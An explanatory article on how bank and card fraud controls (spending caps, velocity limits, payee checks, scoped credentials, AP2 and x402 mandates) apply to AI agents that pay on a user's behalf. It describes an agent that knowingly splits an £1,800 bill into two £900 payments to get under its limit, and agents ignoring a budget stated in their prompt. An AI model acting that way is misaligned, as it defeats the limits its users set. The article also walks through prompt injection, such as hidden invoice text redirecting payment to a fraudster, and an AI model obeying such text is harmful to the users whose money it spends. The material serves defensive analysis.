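# Which payment fraud controls carry over to constraining autonomous AI agents

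## What do payment fraud controls do, and what changes when an AI agent pays?

Payment fraud controls are the limits, checks, delays and refund rules that banks and card networks use to reduce the money people lose to theft and deception. Examples include a daily limit on cash withdrawals, software that scores every card payment for signs of fraud, and a rule that makes a bank refund a customer whom a criminal has tricked. Payment firms designed most of these controls for a human payer who has fairly regular habits, can answer a text message, and may reconsider a payment before it goes through.

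AI agents now give payment orders too. An agent is an AI system that takes actions for a user, including making payments, without the user approving each one. The user is the person or firm whose money it spends. *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* (Pape, 2026) reports that two industry speakers told a 2026 conference that banks had not built their fraud and identity controls for software acting as the customer. They are right, but a control can still work in a setting it wasn't designed for. For example, a £500 cap stops a £600 payment whoever orders it. But a message asking the customer to stop and think has no effect if no person reads it.

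### Two payments from order to settlement

Suppose a small British firm owes a supplier £840 and its bookkeeper pays by bank transfer. The bookkeeper logs in, and the bank checks a password and perhaps a code from a phone. The bookkeeper then enters the amount and the account details of the payee, the person or business being paid. If the firm has never paid that account before, the bank may compare the name the bookkeeper typed with the name on the account, show a warning, or hold the payment for some hours. The bank also checks the balance and any limits, and its software gives the payment a risk score. If nothing stops the payment, the bank sends it over a rail, the system that moves the money. On the UK's instant transfer rail, the supplier's bank usually credits the £840 within seconds, and the supplier can spend it at once. The two banks settle with each other later.

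Nearly all the good chances to prevent a loss come before the bank releases the payment order. Afterwards, the receiving bank may notice a problem with the account and freeze the balance, but a thief who expects this moves the money on quickly. The sending bank can still ask for the money back, but it will get only what the thief has left behind. A rule can also shift the loss from the victim to a bank.

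The same bookkeeper then buys a £120 printer online by card. The shop sends the card details to its own bank, which passes them through a card network such as Visa or Mastercard to the bank that issued the card. The issuing bank checks the card and the available funds, scores the payment for risk, and approves or declines it almost immediately. For a riskier purchase, it may first require a step-up check, which is an extra proof of identity or consent, such as a tap in the bank's app. Approval only reserves the money. The shop collects it later, and settlement commonly takes one to three business days, according to *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026). The cardholder can still dispute the payment for some months. A successful dispute leads to a chargeback, which reverses the payment, usually at the shop's expense.

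Bankers call the transfer a push payment, because the payer's side sends it, and the card purchase a pull payment, because the payee collects it. For fraud control, the most important difference is how much time there is to catch a bad payment. A card network can let some bad payments through because it has days to notice them and months to reverse them. With an instant transfer, the bank has to judge the payment correctly before the money leaves.

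In unauthorised fraud, someone pays from an account without the holder's consent, typically using a stolen card number or password. In authorised push payment (APP) fraud, a criminal tricks the account holder into sending the money, for instance by posing as the bank, or as a supplier with new account details. Identity checks stop much unauthorised fraud because the thief does not have the victim's phone. They do little against APP fraud because the account holder passes every check and then sends the money to the criminal. Banks use warnings, payee checks and delays largely for that reason. RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a December 2026 commentary from the British security think tank, describes two refund regimes in UK law. One covers payments the payer never consented to, and the other, in force since October 2024, covers APP fraud against consumers,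 charities and very small firms.

### What a paying agent is, and how many there are

An agent pays with whatever access the user has given it. The law firm Hogan Lovells' *Agentic payments and the new fraud landscape for retailers* lists saved cards and wallets, delegated permissions and direct software connections. A user may also sign a mandate, a record of what the agent may buy. Some products still require a person to give final confirmation, while others aim for "set and forget" purchasing, mainly for re-orders, subscriptions and small sums. Existing fraud controls work more or less as before if the agent fills a basket and waits for the user to confirm the purchase, but difficulties arise when it pays without that confirmation.

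Payments by AI agents are still rare. Visa processed 281 billion transactions in its latest financial year and did not disclose how many came from agents. Its chief executive, Ryan McInerney, told investors in October that "it all remains very small", as Hobart-Williams (2026) reported in *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions*. According to research that Mastercard cited in July, agents accounted for 0.4% of e-commerce transactions worldwide and 0.2% of their value, though a person probably confirmed some of those purchases. Consumers seem more willing to let AI choose products than pay for them. McInerney made that point in September in PYMNTS's *Visa CEO Says AI Shopping Has Arrived but Agentic Payments Haven’t* (2026), and a survey that Visa (2026) published the next day found that 23% of US consumers trust generative AI to handle payments for them.

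The industry expects this to change. Mastercard's head of product calls the arrival of personal agents such as Meta's Muse a "turning point" (Roberts, 2026, *AI agents are shopping like never before*). Forecasts for 2030 vary widely, from $5 trillion down to a tiny fraction of that. Visa expects automatic invoice payments between businesses to be among the first uses to catch on.

Stablecoin networks record much larger numbers of payments. A stablecoin is a crypto token that tracks the value of an ordinary currency, usually the dollar. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes how a developer loads an agent's wallet with stablecoins, which the agent spends on data, computing or software tools as it works. The most widely used protocol, x402, makes payment part of a web request: the server sends a price, the software returns a signed payment, and an intermediary settles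 it on a blockchain. By the third quarter of 2026, the analysis firm Chainalysis had counted more than 138 million x402 payments on one blockchain, Base, over 87% of them for less than ten cents. Cards are impractical for such small payments because, at the standard US online rate of 2.9% plus 30 cents cited in *The Web4 Agent Economy*, the fee on a ten-cent payment would be about three times the payment.

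But most of that traffic probably has little to do with agents. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), an analysis for the blockchain firm TRM Labs, counted 198.9 million x402 settlements on three blockchains since May 2025, worth $52.7 million in total, or about 26 cents each. Removing addresses that paid themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers left about half the value. Between 0.6% and 7.5% of the remaining value, roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million, appeared to come from agents rather than ordinary scripts. The method may miss agents that repeatedly pay a single service the same price. Even if it misses many, the sums are small, and nobody yet has a long record of agent losses to study, so most of the evidence on how well a control works still comes from payments by people.

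### An invoice with hidden text

A hypothetical case from RUSI illustrates many of the difficulties. The owner of a very small firm lets an agent pay ordinary bills of less than £1,000 each. A fraudster then sends the firm a bill by email, with concealed text that tells the agent to pay into a different account. The agent does so, and the owner never clicks on or approves anything.

Prompt injection is a technique in which an attacker plants text in material an agent reads to make the agent follow the attacker's instructions. It works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one run of text, and cannot reliably tell the user's words from those in a stranger's PDF. The planted text can be invisible to a person, such as white letters on a white page, as long as the agent extracts the characters from the file.

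Suppose an agent receives an £840 invoice that appears to come from a supplier the firm already uses, and only the account number is new. The agent logs in with the access the firm gave it, so the identity check passes. The amount is under the firm's limit, and the firm was expecting a bill. Criminals used the same trick on bookkeepers long before there were agents. A careful bookkeeper would phone the supplier, but the agent pays unless someone has set it up to check. UK rules leave open who then bears the loss.

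### Five ways to lose money through an agent

The same firm could lose money through its agent in other ways, and a control that stops one may be useless against another.

- A thief steals the agent's credentials. Hogan Lovells mentions stolen session tokens and integration keys, compromised devices and malicious browser extensions. A thief could also take over the user's account with the agent's provider, and through it reach every shop account the agent can use. The agent itself need not do anything wrong. This is unauthorised fraud of a familiar kind, with more doors behind the one lock.
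- Someone manipulates the agent, as in the invoice case. The planted text can also be in a product listing, an advertisement or a review, and steer a shopping agent to a spoof seller or a higher price. The credentials are genuine and the order may fall within what the user asked for, yet the user never wanted that purchase from that seller.
- The agent makes a mistake. It pays the same invoice twice, or reads £94.00 as £940, or picks the wrong one of two suppliers with similar names. There is no criminal here. An honest payee will normally return the money, if anyone notices.
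- The agent knowingly exceeds its instructions. "Knowingly" need not imply anything about an inner life: the agent has the limit in front of it and acts against it anyway. Suppose the firm's agent has to clear an overdue bill of £1,800 and pays it as two sums of £900. That is structuring, the splitting of a sum into smaller payments so that each stays under a limit. A mistake can fall anywhere, whereas an agent that is working round a control will put its payments exactly where the control does not reach.
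- A genuine seller overcharges. The supplier is real and the bank details are correct, but the bill is £940 for £600 of work. Every check on the payee's identity passes, as it should. The firm does at least know whom to complain to.

Only credential theft fits clearly into the old division between unauthorised and APP fraud. Manipulating an agent resembles APP fraud, except that the fraudster deceives software rather than the account holder. A mistake involves no fraud, and in many cases neither does an inflated bill.

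### What a control relies on

One can judge whether a control carries over to agents by identifying what it relies on and checking whether that is still present when an agent orders the payment.

Some controls only enforce a numerical limit. A spending cap limits the value of a single payment or of all payments in a period, and a velocity limit restricts the number or total value of payments in a given time. As long as the bank counts every payment correctly, a daily cap of £2,000 holds total payments to that amount, whether a thief, a planted instruction or a misread decimal point caused them.

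Other controls check the payee: whether the name matches the account, whether the customer has paid it before, and whether earlier victims have reported it. These checks matter in the invoice case because only the account number is wrong. The bank can run them without knowing who or what ordered the payment. They don't help against a real supplier who overcharges.

On-screen warnings rely on a person reconsidering. Cooling-off periods, which are fixed waits before an order or a risky account change takes effect, mostly do too. Hodge points out that on x402 the agent signs and the go-between settles with no review in between, which leaves no place for "a confirmation step, a hold, a review queue". This describes only one protocol, and a firm could still require approval before its agent signs a payment, though each approval would use some of the time the firm wanted the agent to save.

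Anomaly scoring rates each payment by how far it departs from the account's normal behaviour or how closely it resembles known fraud, so it relies on stable past behaviour, which a new agent lacks. In late 2025 the median x402 wallet made its first payment 73 days after its first deposit; by the third quarter of 2026, Grigera Naón reports, the wait was down to 18 minutes. Ordinary payments by software can also look strange by human standards. Hodge describes payments that fall below nearly every value threshold but exceed nearly every count threshold.

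Chargebacks and refund rules can reverse a loss or move it to someone else. They act after the payment, so how the order came about matters less, provided that somebody notices the loss and the rules cover it. Customers can also abuse them. Hogan Lovells expects some to keep the goods and claim that the agent bought them without being asked.

Many controls rely on two of these things at once, so one part of a control can carry over to agents without the other. For example, a new-payee hold is a delay, lower limit or extra check on payments to an account the user has not paid before. Suppose the bank sees that the account on the doctored invoice is new and holds the £840 for a day. The bank needs only knowledge of the payee to spot the new account, so it can do this as well for an agent as for a bookkeeper. But the delay is useful only if someone at the firm looks at the payment and rings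 the supplier, because otherwise the fraudster gets the money a day later.

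## Do spending caps and velocity limits bound what an agent can lose?

A spending cap is the obvious first control for an agent because it works even if nobody reads a warning or calls the supplier. How much it protects the user depends on what the bank counts, when the count resets, and how long bad payments go unnoticed.

### How the counting works

A per-payment cap doesn't bound the total, because an agent with a €50 cap can pay €50 a thousand times. A cumulative cap does, because it covers all payments in a period. A limit on the number of payments also bounds the total if the bank combines it with a per-payment cap, since ten payments of at most €50 cannot exceed €500. Count limits are most useful when an error repeats. An agent stuck in a loop buying the same ten-cent item would make 2,000 purchases before reaching a €200 cap, but a ten-payment limit would stop it after €1.

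To enforce a cumulative cap, the bank must decide which earlier payments still count. With a fixed window, it keeps a running total and resets it at a set time, usually midnight. With a rolling window, it adds up the payments of the past 24 hours each time a new payment order arrives. With a token bucket, a method from network engineering, it keeps an allowance that refills steadily up to a maximum. Each payment reduces the allowance, and the bank refuses any payment larger than what is left.

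These rules determine the most an agent can lose. Let C be the cap, W the length of the window, and T the time between the first bad payment and the moment someone stops the agent. Under a rolling window, the agent can spend at most C in any period of length W. The number of such periods needed to cover T is T/W, rounded up to a whole number, so the loss is at most C times that number. A fixed window allows one further C, because the bad payments can start just before a reset and use up both the old allowance and the new one. Under a token bucket that holds B and refills at a rate r, the agent can spend at most B + rT, which is a full bucket plus the refills during T.

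For one agent, the limits work out as follows.

| Limit | Most in a few minutes | Most in any 24 hours | Most in any 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| €200 per calendar day | €400 | €400 | €6,200 |
| €200 per rolling 24 hours | €200 | €200 | €6,000 |
| Bucket of €200, refilling at €200 a day | just over €200 | €400 | €6,200 |
| Bucket of €50, refilling at €150 a day | just over €50 | €200 | €4,550 |

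The small bucket limits sudden losses best, but it also refuses every payment above €50.

Now suppose a firm runs five agents, each with a cap of €200 a day. All five read the same web page with planted instructions and start paying a thief. If nobody notices for 30 days, the firm can lose 5 × €200 × 30 = €30,000. If someone reviews the accounts every three days and stops the agents, the firm can lose at most €3,000. These figures assume that each cap applies to a rolling 24-hour window. If the caps reset at midnight instead, a theft that starts partway through a day can take another €200 from each agent, raising the totals to €31,000 and €4,000. A single agent can then spend €400 within minutes, half just before midnight and half just after, and all five together can spend €2,000.

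Even with a cap of €200 a day, losses can reach €30,000 if nobody reviews the accounts for 150 days, which is a lot for a small firm. Halving either the cap or the time between reviews roughly halves the worst-case loss, and it's often easier to check the accounts more often than to make the agents work with half the money.

### Limits that banks already apply

Some caps reset only when the payer proves their identity again, no matter how much time has passed. EU law generally requires strong customer authentication for electronic payments, meaning proof of identity from two independent elements, such as a phone and a fingerprint. *Exemptions from Strong Customer Authentication*, a chapter of the EU's technical rules on payments, lets banks skip that proof for contactless payments of up to €50. The exemption lasts until the payments since the last full check exceed €150 in total or five in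 number. For small online payments, the limits are €30 per payment and €100 or five payments between checks.

The EBA, the EU's banking regulator, confirmed that a bank may apply only one of the two limits, either on total value or on the number of payments. A bank that only counts payments can therefore let through five contactless payments of €50, or €250 in total, without a check, while one that only adds up their value can let through many tiny payments. An agent buying data online at ten cents a time could make only five purchases before a bank that counts payments asked for authentication, but about 1,000 before a bank that adds up their value did.

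Under both versions, the count goes back to zero when the customer authenticates, though the EBA noted in another answer that the rules do not prescribe a technical method for the reset. Tying the reset to authentication removes T from the calculation. If each of the five agents in the example had a €200 allowance that refilled only when a person approved it, the firm could lose at most €1,000, even if nobody looked at the accounts for a month. But someone has to approve every €200, and a person who approves out of habit will also refill the allowance for a thief.

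A small stored balance has a similar effect. The Reserve Bank of India's *Amendment to Framework for Facilitating Small Value Digital Payments in Offline Mode* limits UPI Lite, a wallet for small payments, to ₹1,000 per payment and a balance of ₹5,000. A stablecoin wallet likewise caps an agent's spending at the amount the developer has loaded. If the developer turns on automatic top-ups, though, the wallet refills over time, and the limit on top-ups becomes the real cap.

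Brazil has experimented more with caps than most countries. Its instant transfer system, Pix, handled almost 80 billion payments in 2025. Banco Central do Brasil's *Resolução BCB nº 142, de 23 de setembro de 2021* (2021) limits transfers between individuals to a total of R$1,000 per account between 8 pm and 6 am, partly in response to kidnappers who forced victims to send money at night. The limit also covers payments scheduled in the evening for settlement before 6 am. A customer can ask for a higher limit, but an increase requested online takes at least 24 hours. Without that delay, an attacker could have an agent with full access to a bank account raise the cap and spend the money immediately.

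In January 2023 Brazil abolished the separate limit on each Pix payment, according to ABCD Jornal's *Limite de transação deixa de existir e horário noturno é flexibilizado* (2023). Under Banco Central do Brasil's *Instrução Normativa nº 331, de 1º de dezembro de 2022* (2022), banks set maximum totals for daytime and nighttime instead. The per-payment limit had added little, because customers could still reach the period's total by making several payments. In November 2024 the central bank brought back a per-payment limit for a riskier case, payments from a device the customer has not registered. These are limited to R$200 each and R$1,000 a day, according to Banco Central do Brasil's *Relatório de Gestão do Pix* (2025).

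India's limits come closest to a cap designed for agents. UPI Circle lets an account holder delegate payments to others on UPI, the country's instant payment system. *RBI Governor Launches Key Digital Payment Initiatives at Global Fintech Festival 2024* (2024), from UPI's operator, NPCI, sets the limits for full delegation at ₹5,000 per payment and ₹15,000 a month (less than $200), with up to five delegates. NPCI opened the scheme to software and connected devices in October 2025. Khaitan & Co's *Enabling Agentic Payments on UPI Rails* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists the same two limits for each device, plus a total of ₹5,000 in the first 24 hours. Devices can pay only merchants in India, and the account holder's bank must check the identity of both device and user before each debit.

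Total losses can still exceed the ₹15,000 monthly cap. Five devices can together spend ₹75,000 a month. For human delegates, one UPI app allows a delegation to last up to five years, according to Outlook Money's *BHIM rolls out delegated UPI payments with spending caps and long validity*. If nobody reviews the payments, a single delegate spending the maximum each month could spend ₹900,000 over that period.

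There is little evidence on how much fraud any of these limits has prevented. The security section of Banco Central do Brasil's report describes the Pix limits without estimating their effect. Since 2020, India has required banks to let cardholders set their own limits. RBI's discussion paper *Exploring safeguards in digital payments to curb frauds* (2026) calls this facility effective at reducing fraud but gives no figures. The case for caps therefore rests mainly on the arithmetic, which is sound if the system enforces its stated cap.

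### A limit in the prompt is only a request

The simplest way to limit an agent is to write the budget into its instructions. Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* by having AI agents repair faulty programs. They measured spending in tokens, the pieces of text a language model reads and writes. In the main experiment, agents with no stated budget used an average of 10,088 tokens per run. Agents told they had 1,532 tokens, with nothing to enforce the limit, used an average of 9,281. When a separate program cut agents off at the limit, they used about 600. Telling agents about the enforced limit did not help them solve more tasks.

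These were small open models spending tokens, and stronger models handle money better. In *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026), 12 recent models passed 304 of 324 tasks that involved buying data within a budget. This good record doesn't bound what an agent can lose, because an instruction planted on a web page can still make an agent act as if its budget had gone up.

The limit therefore has to be enforced by software that the agent can't change or persuade, such as the bank's systems, the wallet, or a gateway that holds the payment credentials. *Agent Contracts* (2026) distinguishes soft limits, which the agent can ignore, from hard ones, which a separate program checks between the agent's actions. A single action can still exceed a hard limit if its cost isn't known until it finishes. This can happen with services that charge by use, but not with an £840 invoice, because the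 bank knows the amount before it pays. The solution is to set aside the highest possible charge first, or to limit the next action to what is left in the budget. *Concordat* (2026), a software framework for agents, uses the second method for tokens, capping the length of a model's next response at the number remaining.

A limit placed outside the model can still fail. An early version of *Concordat* accepted negative amounts, so an agent could increase its own allowance by giving another agent a negative amount. It also let runs continue after the dollar budget had reached zero. The developers fixed both faults in the next version. In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) checked their own work on agent budgets and six times found a limit that they had declared but that no code enforced. These are ordinary software errors, and they are hard to spot because a limit that doesn't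 work looks the same as one that no agent has reached yet. A firm can test its limits by deliberately trying to overspend before it gives the agent real money.

Enforcing the limit close to where the money moves also helps. Since September 2025, payment firms without central bank authorisation and institutions that connect through an outside technology provider have been barred from making Pix payments above R$15,000. The central settlement system rejects such payments automatically, so the cap holds even if an attacker controls the institution's own software.

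### Simultaneous payments, retries and extra wallets

An agent can exceed its daily spending cap if the software checks the total first and records the payment afterwards. Suppose the agent has spent €150 of its €200 for the day, and two of its processes each order a €50 payment at the same time. If the software checks both orders before recording either payment, both go through and the total is €250. With 20 simultaneous orders, it could reach €1,150.

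Programmers call this a race condition, and thieves have exploited it for years. The bitcoin bank Flexcoin closed in 2014 after a thief used simultaneous transfers to overdraw accounts. *ACIDRain* (Warszawski and Bailis, 2017) studied the problem in online shops, and the paper's slides report 22 new vulnerabilities affecting as many as two million sites or more. Warszawski and Bailis note that low traffic hides many of these errors in normal use. A person checking out rarely sends two orders in the same fraction of a second, but an agent that splits a job among parallel workers may do so all day, even without an attacker.

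The same gap exists in x402 payments. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026) reports a test that sent 20 simultaneous requests with the same payment, repeated over 50 rounds. In 6% of the rounds, the service delivered twice but collected only one payment. The seller loses money because the blockchain settles each payment only once. If a spending counter had the same gap, the payer would lose money instead.

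The remedy is to check and record each order in a single step, so that the second order waits until the first is in the total. *APEX* (Uddin, Mouzam and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that takes this approach for a simulated version of UPI. The prototype is designed to run on a single machine. It allows up to $10 per request and $100 a day, and locks its ledger while it settles a payment. This is harder for a bank or card network that approves payments in several data centres, because the centres must either share one total or divide the allowance in advance.

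Retries can also lead to duplicate payments that fit under the cap. Suppose an agent's €50 payment succeeds, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The agent treats the payment as failed and sends it again, and the user pays twice unless the system recognises the repeat. The usual solution is an idempotency key, a unique label that the software attaches to each intended payment and reuses for every retry, so that the system returns the first result instead of paying again. If the result is unknown, the amount should keep counting towards the cap until the system establishes what happened.

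Such failures are common in the new protocols. *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (2026) describes how routine retries and parallel workers can replay a payment if nobody records which payments have been used. In *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026), Jiang, Yu and colleagues used a program to search the possible sequences of events in four protocols for violations. They found 40 previously undocumented problems and note that many violations appear only when retries, simultaneous sessions or reusable credentials combine. Each step can be valid even if the user never authorised the result.

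A cap can also miss most of an agent's spending if the agent has several ways to pay. A user might give an agent a card, a stablecoin wallet and accounts at three shops with saved payment details. The real limit is then the sum of the separate limits. Brazil's night limit applies per account and per payment system, so a customer with two accounts has two allowances. Agents that create other agents can also multiply allowances. *Concordat* prevents this by subtracting whatever an agent hands on from its own budget, so the total stays the same however many agents there are. Bhardwaj and colleagues show why a shared total also matters for repeated attempts at a task, because if each part of a system has its own budget for sending work back, two parts can send it back to each other for ever while both still appear to have budget left.

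A single limit on the whole bank account would cover more of the spending. RBI's discussion paper proposes limits that customers could set across all digital payment channels, and a kill switch that stops all digital payments at once. It suggests that banks might exempt payment mandates and standing instructions. The exemption makes sense for a monthly electricity bill, but an agent may well pay under a mandate too, and neither control would then apply to its payments.

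### Choosing the amount

A user can set a cap by working backwards from the loss they could bear. Suppose the firm with five agents could stand to lose €1,000 and reviews its accounts every three days. Under rolling windows, each agent can then have €1,000 / (5 × 3), or about €67 a day. With a daily review, each could have €200. The firm then needs to check the cap against what the agents actually buy. If one of them regularly pays a €150 bill, a cap of €67 a day is too low, and the firm will have to review more often or handle that bill separately.

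A tight cap blocks some ordinary payments. In 2025, 21% of Pix payments between individuals and 8% of those from individuals to businesses were above R$200, according to Banco Central do Brasil, so a R$200 cap on every payment would have stopped them. The 8% is probably the better guide for a shopping agent, though the blocked purchases would make up a much larger share of the money spent. Very low caps are attractive because fraud losses are concentrated in larger payments (in India, those above ₹10,000 account for about 98.5% of reported fraud by value), but fraudsters can ask for smaller sums if larger ones stop working.

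Experiments with agents show the same trade-off. When Nabi and colleagues enforced their token limit, the share of programs that the agents repaired fell from 73.5% to 53.5%. The cost per successful repair also fell to roughly a twelfth of its previous level, because the agents stopped using tokens on problems they were unlikely to solve. Whether the limit is worthwhile depends on how much harm an unfinished task does. In the small test by Uddin and colleagues, adding caps cut spending from $550 to $400 and the overall success rate from 67% to 53%, though their test included deliberate overspending that the caps were supposed to block.

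A cap can also waste money by stopping an agent halfway. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) raises this problem with usage limits on AI models, where users pay for work that the limit then cuts off. The problem can be worse with purchases. An agent with €200 might buy a non-refundable €170 flight and then be unable to pay €60 for the hotel. It would do better to add up the cost of the whole trip and ask the user for a higher limit before buying anything.

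Exceptions for known payees can make a low cap more practical. Brazilian banks must let customers register accounts that can receive more than the usual limit, and online registrations need at least 24 hours to take effect. A firm could do the same for its agents by setting a low general cap and higher caps for its landlord and main suppliers. Each exception should apply to the supplier's account number, not just its name, or the higher cap would also cover payments to the fraudster with the doctored invoice.

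### Bad payments that fit under the cap

A spending cap limits how much an agent pays, whether or not each payment is correct. In one of the tasks set by Chen and colleagues, agents had $0.024 to spend on financial data. After 12 purchases at $0.001 each, a seller asked to be paid again for a sheet the agent had already bought. Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid, bringing its total to $0.013, and failed the task because of the duplicate payment. Claude Opus 5.5 refused, bought the sheet from another seller for $0.010, and passed with a total of $0.022. A cap of $0.015 would have allowed Sonnet's duplicate payment and blocked Opus's purchase. The benchmark counts Opus's choice as correct, though some clients might prefer Sonnet's smaller bill.

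The results across all the models show the same pattern. Sonnet 5.5 passed all 27 tasks in the budget group but only 7 of the 26 that involved dishonest sellers. When a seller asked for a second payment for the same data, the 12 models paid in 52 of 108 cases. The amounts were tiny, the sellers were simulated, and each model tried each task only once. The company behind the benchmark also runs the gateway the models used. Even so, the test shows that an agent that is good at staying within its budget can still be bad at noticing that someone is cheating it.

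Lowering the cap would not solve the problem of the invoice with hidden text either, because a £500 cap would block the real supplier's £840 bill along with the fraudster's £840 request.

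## Can a payment credential carry the user's instructions?

A bank could tell the supplier's £840 request from the fraudster's if the agent's payment credential included the firm's intended payee. A payment credential is whatever an agent presents to make a payment, such as a password, card number or signed message. A plain card number carries no instructions, so anyone who has it can try to pay any shop any amount up to the card's limit. A scoped credential works only within set limits on amount, payee, purpose or time. Banks issued scoped credentials long before AI agents existed, and the new agent schemes mostly extend them.

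### Codes and cards that banks already restrict

Strong customer authentication shows that the account holder took part in a payment, but a code from a phone doesn't by itself show what they approved. EU rules therefore require dynamic linking for remote payments. The bank must show the payer the amount and the payee, and the approval code works only for that amount and that payee. When nobody knows the final amount yet, as with some hotel bookings, the code covers the sum the customer agreed to have blocked on the card. For a batch of payments, it covers the total and the listed payees.

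Suppose a bookkeeper approves €840 for a supplier, and malicious software on the laptop swaps in another account number before the order reaches the bank. The code no longer matches the account number, so the bank rejects the payment. If the invoice already had the fraudster's account number, though, the bookkeeper approves a payment to the fraudster and the code is valid. Dynamic linking catches changes made after the approval, but the payer has to notice anything that was wrong before it.

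When an agent makes a payment, there may be no person checking the amount and payee. If a firm gives its agent the banking password and lets it read the codes sent by text message, the agent can supply both proofs of identity itself, and the bank will show these details only to the agent.

Card issuers restrict credentials in two other ways. In tokenisation, the card network replaces the card number with a token that works only on one device or at one shop. A thief who steals a shop's stored tokens can't spend them elsewhere. A virtual card is an extra card number with its own limits, such as a maximum spend of €120, one named shop and expiry on Friday. The issuer checks these limits when the shop requests approval, so they hold whether a person or an agent entered the number.

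Some virtual cards are locked to a category of merchant instead. The shop's bank assigns the category code, which covers the whole business. A card locked to shoe shops could be used to buy a handbag in one of them, but would be declined at a sports shop that had the right shoes. The issuer generally sees the shop and the total but not the items bought.

### What the European fraud figures show

A joint report by the EBA (2025) and the European Central Bank put payment fraud in the European Economic Area at €4.2 billion in 2024, or about 0.002% of the value of all payments, up from €3.5 billion in 2023. They found that strong authentication still works against the fraud it was designed for, especially with cards, but fraud that manipulates the payer is growing. A&O Shearman's *Key takeaways from the EBA and ECB joint 2025 report* reports that fraudulent credit transfers rose 24% to €2.5 billion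 and card fraud rose 4% to €1.3 billion. Credit transfers have one of the lowest fraud rates, but each one can be large, according to Payment Expert's *Credit transfer fraud losses hit 2.5bn* (2025).

Card fraud was 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the EEA, where EU law does not require strong authentication, according to Plenitude Consulting's *EBA and ECB Release Report on Payment Fraud* (2025). Authentication is not the only reason for this gap, because purchases from distant shops differ in other ways too. Thieves with stolen card details also look for shops that won't ask for a code, so some of the fraud that authentication prevents in Europe has probably moved abroad.

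Comparisons within Europe can instead understate how much authentication reduces fraud. Banks may skip authentication for payments they judge to be low-risk, so the payments they do authenticate were riskier to begin with. Silent Eight's *The joint EBA ECB 2025 payment fraud report* notes that some authenticated payments had higher fraud rates even though authentication lowers fraud overall. Exempting low-risk payments could produce that result even if every authentication check reduced fraud. A bank could measure the effect by requiring authentication on a random sample of the payments it would normally exempt.

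The figures are still good evidence that authentication stops many thieves who have only a card number, but they are weak evidence about agents because they come from a system in which a person holds the phone. The growth in payer manipulation is probably a better guide to what happens when someone deceives an agent that holds valid credentials.

### How the agent versions work

The new schemes differ in who approves the payment and in how much of the user's instruction reaches the firm that checks it.

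| Credential | Who authorises it | What it fixes | Who checks it, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU dynamic linking | The payer, for each payment | One amount and one payee | The payer's bank, before the money leaves |
| AP2, user present | The user, for the final order | The shop's exact order, payee, amount and card | The user's credential provider, the shop and the shop's payment processor, before the charge |
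| AP2, user absent | The user signs limits, and the agent signs the final order | The same, within the user's limits | The same firms, which also compare the order with the limits |
| Visa and Mastercard agent tokens | The user, when registering the card with an agent | One agent, plus any limits on shop, amount and time | The network or card issuer, when the shop requests approval |
| Stripe's shared payment token | The user, in the agent's app | Amount, currency, shop, checkout session and expiry | Stripe, when the shop charges the token |
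| x402 stablecoin payment | Whoever controls the wallet's key, often the agent's own software | Payee, amount and time window | The stablecoin's program on the blockchain, at settlement |

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) puts the most instructions into the credential. It relies on two standard cryptographic tools. A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular secret key approved a document. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character of the document.

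The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, requires two mandates for each purchase. The shop receives a checkout mandate, which specifies what the agent may buy. The payment firms receive a payment mandate, which specifies how much the agent may pay and to whom. Both contain the hash of an order that the shop has signed, so an approval for one basket doesn't work for another.

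1. The agent fills a basket, and the shop signs an order listing the items and the price.
2. The agent drafts both mandates and sends them to a trusted surface, an approval screen that must run without a language model.
3. The user reads the screen and confirms, perhaps with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs the mandates.
4. The credential provider, which supplies the user's card or other means of payment, checks the payment mandate and issues a payment token.
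5. The shop compares the checkout mandate with its own order and charges the token through its payment processor, which checks that the token belongs to that order.

If the user expects to be away, they instead sign open mandates, which set limits and name the agent's own signing key. When the agent later finds a suitable basket, it signs the final mandates with that key and presents both sets of mandates. The shop and the payment firms then check that the order falls within the limits. They must use ordinary program code for this check rather than a language model, so that text planted on a product page can't get an order outside the limits approved.

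An open mandate fits awkwardly with EU dynamic linking because the user may have signed a price range and a list of shops, while dynamic linking requires one amount and one payee. The user may also not have signed personally, since AP2 lets the company behind the agent sign with its own key after the user consents on screen. The other firms then have to trust that company.

Visa and Mastercard have extended card tokenisation to agents. The user registers a card with the agent's provider and proves their identity to the issuer, and the network then creates a token for that agent. The issuer can cancel this token without replacing the card. *Signed but Unbound* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) notes that on card networks, the issuer of a scoped token checks its merchant, amount and expiry before any money moves.

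The issuer can do this better if it knows that software is paying. PayPal, describing an earlier version of AP2, says the payment mandate shows issuers and networks that an agent is involved and whether the user is present. Visa has a separate Trusted Agent Protocol, which adds a signed statement of the agent's identity to the agent's web requests to a shop, according to Eco's *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol Explained*. The shop can then distinguish a registered agent from an unknown bot, but a registered agent can still buy the wrong thing.

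Stripe's shared payment tokens are part of the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which Stripe developed with OpenAI. The user chooses goods in the agent's app and confirms the purchase, the agent passes a token to the shop, and the shop charges it through Stripe. The token's limits are about as tight as AP2's when the user is present, but the user signs no mandate that the shop can verify, so the shop has to trust that the agent's provider obtained consent.

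Jiang and colleagues found a related gap in this protocol. When a purchase requires a step-up check, the record of a successful check doesn't have to include the shop, the amount or the checkout session. The record alone therefore can't show which purchase the user approved, which dynamic linking was meant to establish. Other systems involved in the payment might still catch a mismatch.

### What an x402 wallet signs

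On x402, the wallet signs a message containing the payer, the payee, the amount, a time window and a one-time number. The stablecoin's contract, the program on the blockchain that moves the coins, checks these details at settlement. The contract has no record of what the user asked for or what the agent ordered.

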